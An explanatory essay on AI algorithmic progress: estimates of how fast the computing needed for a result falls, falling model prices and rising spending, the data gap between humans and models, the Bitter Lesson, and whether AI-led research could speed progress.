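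Some of the gain may come from training models on the kinds of problems that benchmarks test. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) compares Qwen3, a newer model trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, with the older Llama 2. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 more accurately, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

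Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, has become much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho found estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. But that guess also covers reinforcement learning and other later training, for which there is little public data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, measures how quickly later models match an existing ability. Matching an ability is easier than reaching it first, partly because a new model can be trained on an older one's outputs.

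| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at 2023 scale | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 18 months |
| Ho's guess in 2026 | All training | 10 | 3.6 months |
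| MIRI | Matching an existing ability | 60 | 2 months |

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, lists three estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). They support each other less than they seem to, because one is the 2024 study, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the price of running models rather than the computing used to train them.

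### Ten years of halving

If the computing needed for a result halves every h months, then after ten years it has fallen by a factor of

2^(120/h)

| Halving time | Factor after ten years | Cost of repeating a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 33,000 | $31,000 |
| 16 months | 180 | $5.5 million |
| 24 months | 32 | $31 million |

Small differences in the halving time become enormous. The 2024 study's own interval, 5 to 14 months, gives anything from 17 million to 380.

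Cheaper chips add to the savings. Epoch AI (2026) reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, it would grow 54-fold in ten years. The recent gain is similar, as Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds Nvidia's GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 chip. If computing became 37 times cheaper again, a $1 billion training run would cost less than $1 million even at the slowest rate in the table.

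Training the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy repeated it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attributes a factor of about 10 of the drop to cheaper hardware, 3 to needing less computing, and a little over 2 to using the chips more fully. Without cheaper hardware, the cost would have halved about every 22 months, so the slowest row is not too pessimistic.

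For the 8-month trend to last, researchers would have to keep finding improvements as large as the transformer, because most of the others that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed saved less than a third of the computing. They would also need new sources of good data. And the computing now used to reach a given result would still have to be far above the minimum that any method needs, though nobody knows what that minimum is.

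If the largest gains appear only at scale, computing must keep growing too. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 1.3 million. Even if chips became 54 times as cost-effective, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the world economy now produces in a year. Unless the economy grows enormously, computing can't keep growing that fast through 2036, and gains that depend on it should slow.

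### Falling prices and rising spending

Customers see the price of using a model, not the cost of training it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another did as well for $0.0004.

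We shouldn't extend that rate for ten years. The price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it, so part of the fall in price is a fall in profit margins. Investors who cover AI companies' losses may also be holding prices down.

A broader measure shows a much slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they fell by about half each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models do more reasoning before they answer and so produce more text. The estimated annual fall is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of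 models, but it shifted the estimate by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a total annual fall of 0.73.

Lower prices have not reduced spending. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Companies bought many more chips even as they got more out of each one.

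This happens when a lower price makes new uses worthwhile. Suppose a law firm pays $50 per contract to have AI check its ten largest contracts each month. If the price falls by 99%, to 50 cents, the firm may check all 3,000 of its monthly contracts, which would raise its bill from $500 to $1,500. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. A lower price doesn't always increase spending. If the firm had only 500 contracts a month, its bill would fall by half.

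### How much experience people and machines need

A person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, according to Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. The leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words or pieces of words. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, though based on these figures it could be as low as about 50,000-fold.

For driving, Patel estimates the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even after counting a teenager's 16 years of life as training. The size of the gap depends on which miles we count. The table is based on an average speed of 30 mph, 20 hours of driving practice and about 90,000 waking hours before that practice.

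| Driving experience | Hours | Compared with practice alone | Compared with practice and 16 years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings in Waymo's scaling study | 447,000 | 22,000 times | 5 times |
| Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| 10 billion miles by Tesla owners with supervised software | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,700 times |

Only the Tesla row supports Patel's estimate, and Tesla can't collect data from all those miles. But the figure of 5 is too low, because the models in Waymo's study drove only in simulation. An hour of childhood also isn't equivalent to an hour of driving, so we can't use the last column to determine how efficient either learner is.

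*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that most comparisons of how much data people and AI systems need to learn a task are unfair, because people already know so much when they start. It describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so players couldn't recognize ladders, keys or monsters. People took less than 2 minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the disguised version.

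The post also estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text contains. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent. Gwern makes the same objection in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He also doubts that choosing what to explore explains why children learn efficiently, since their choices don't look especially good.

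Evolution is another possible explanation. Patel points out that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes, so the genome can't hold the equivalent of a trained model. It could hold good learning rules and drives such as curiosity. In that case, people do have a better way of learning, even if it took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

Schooling probably explains less. Children learn most of their language without lessons, and training small language models on material in a planned order has helped little. Patel's fairest comparison is about learning a new skill after a general education. An educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn a new programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill.

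Size may account for part of the gap. The brain has around 150 trillion connections, and larger models need less data. The usual formula for a language model's error is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term. In a model that divides its computing well, the two terms are similar in size, so the last one could then nearly double without increasing the error. With β at about 0.28, that means 8 or 9 times less text. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size alone can't explain a gap of thousands or more.

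Model size may matter more in a car, where onboard memory limits it. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, or about one for every 5,000 connections in the brain. A smaller model needs more examples to reach the same error as a larger one, and below a certain size it can't reach that error however many examples it gets.

Even if models do need far more data than people to learn, that may not be a practical problem, because a company can train a model once and copy it. If a billion people use a model trained on 30 trillion words, that is 30,000 words per person, about as many as someone hears in a day. Software trained on 10 billion miles and used in 2 million cars needs 5,000 miles of training per car. A learner drives only about 600 miles in 20 hours of practice, but every new driver has to practise separately.

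### More computing or a new way to learn

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known case for relying on computing power. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then general methods that could use more computing power, through search or learning, overtook those programs. Sutton expected this to continue as computing got cheaper.

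Driving mostly followed this pattern. Waymo and Tesla both replaced hand-written rules with learned models, although Waymo kept its maps, lidar and safety checks. But Sutton's argument favors general methods, not any particular one, and paying experts to prepare examples for one skill after another looks much like building in human knowledge. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this approach would be "doomed" if researchers were close to an AI that learns as people do.

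Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also expects a change. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that an age of research would begin in 2026. He now runs a company that does such research, so he has an interest in this being true. AI's results in mathematics and programming during 2026 came from existing methods. This weakens the claim that progress needed a better method, though one may still be found.

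Reinforcement learning on long tasks may well look wasteful by 2036. An AI may write millions of words of reasoning and then learn only whether it passed, which is at most one bit of information. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) estimates that the longest chains of reasoning yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text). That bit can still be worth the computation, because it concerns the skill the company wants to improve.

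A method that learns from less data may need more computing. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, learns a model of each game and plans inside it. After the equivalent of two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, though it failed badly at some that require long exploration. It learned from so little play by reusing each piece of experience many times. For language models, companies have usually found fresh text cheaper than the extra computing. Some of the apparent waste of data is therefore a sensible way to save computing.

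Byrnes disagrees that known methods are enough. He points out that nobody can give an existing algorithm 18 years of video, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours in a car, and get a human-level driver. He guesses that a much better algorithm could train human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. The forum post's author gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but it would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's onboard computer has. We would learn more from an experiment like that than from further arguments about how much childhood prepares people to drive.

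### AI as the researcher

AI may find the better methods itself. METR has estimated that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If AI cut the halving time from 8 months to 4 for a whole decade, the ten-year factor would rise from 33,000 to about a billion. If the speedup lasted only one year, the factor would rise less than threefold, so the length of the speedup matters more than its initial size.

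Faster research is hard to sustain because, as Cotra explains, it also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Limited computing power for experiments also slows progress, because small experiments may not reveal improvements that appear only in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as a company has enough computing power to use them. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms would achieve little until the company got more chips.

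Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this brake is weak, and gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing it used in 2025, and finds that its 2025 methods would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match it. The company concludes that its methods have become 3.3 times as efficient (10 divided by 3). But if it trained a model with the new methods and only the 2025 amount of computing, the old methods would need 2.5 times as much to match it, so the gain at constant computing is 2.5. The correction is modest because only one year of growth in computing separates the two models, whereas the 2023 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues includes many years of growth.

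Companies could settle much of this by publishing the real numbers. Other limits would remain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data shortages will slow AI-led progress but not stop it. A July 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that millions of AI researchers would still have to divide their work and combine the results.

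### When an inefficient method is worth using

A company that knows a cheaper method is coming could wait for it. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every 8 months. Waiting 8 months saves $500 million. If the model would earn $2 billion a year after running costs, the company gives up about $1.3 billion by waiting, so it should train now. If the model would earn only $600 million a year, the company gives up $400 million, which is less than it saves, so it should wait. With this halving time, the company breaks even if the model's annual earnings are three-quarters of today's training cost.

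Cheaper methods often arrive only because someone paid for the expensive ones, which the calculation doesn't account for. Researchers learned how to divide computing between model size and data by training many models, some with a poor balance of the two. Waymo trained its newer driving software on data from miles driven with the older software. If every developer had waited for cheaper methods, the cost would have fallen much more slowly.

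Spending can still be wasteful when several companies pay to learn the same thing, as Uber, Argo and Cruise did, or when a company keeps using a method after a better one is available. OpenAI used more computing to train GPT-4.5 than it later used for GPT-5, because in between it shifted its effort to training a smaller model further. Some of the money spent on GPT-4.5 looks wasted now, but to call it a mistake, we would have to show that OpenAI could have known in advance that the smaller model would do better.
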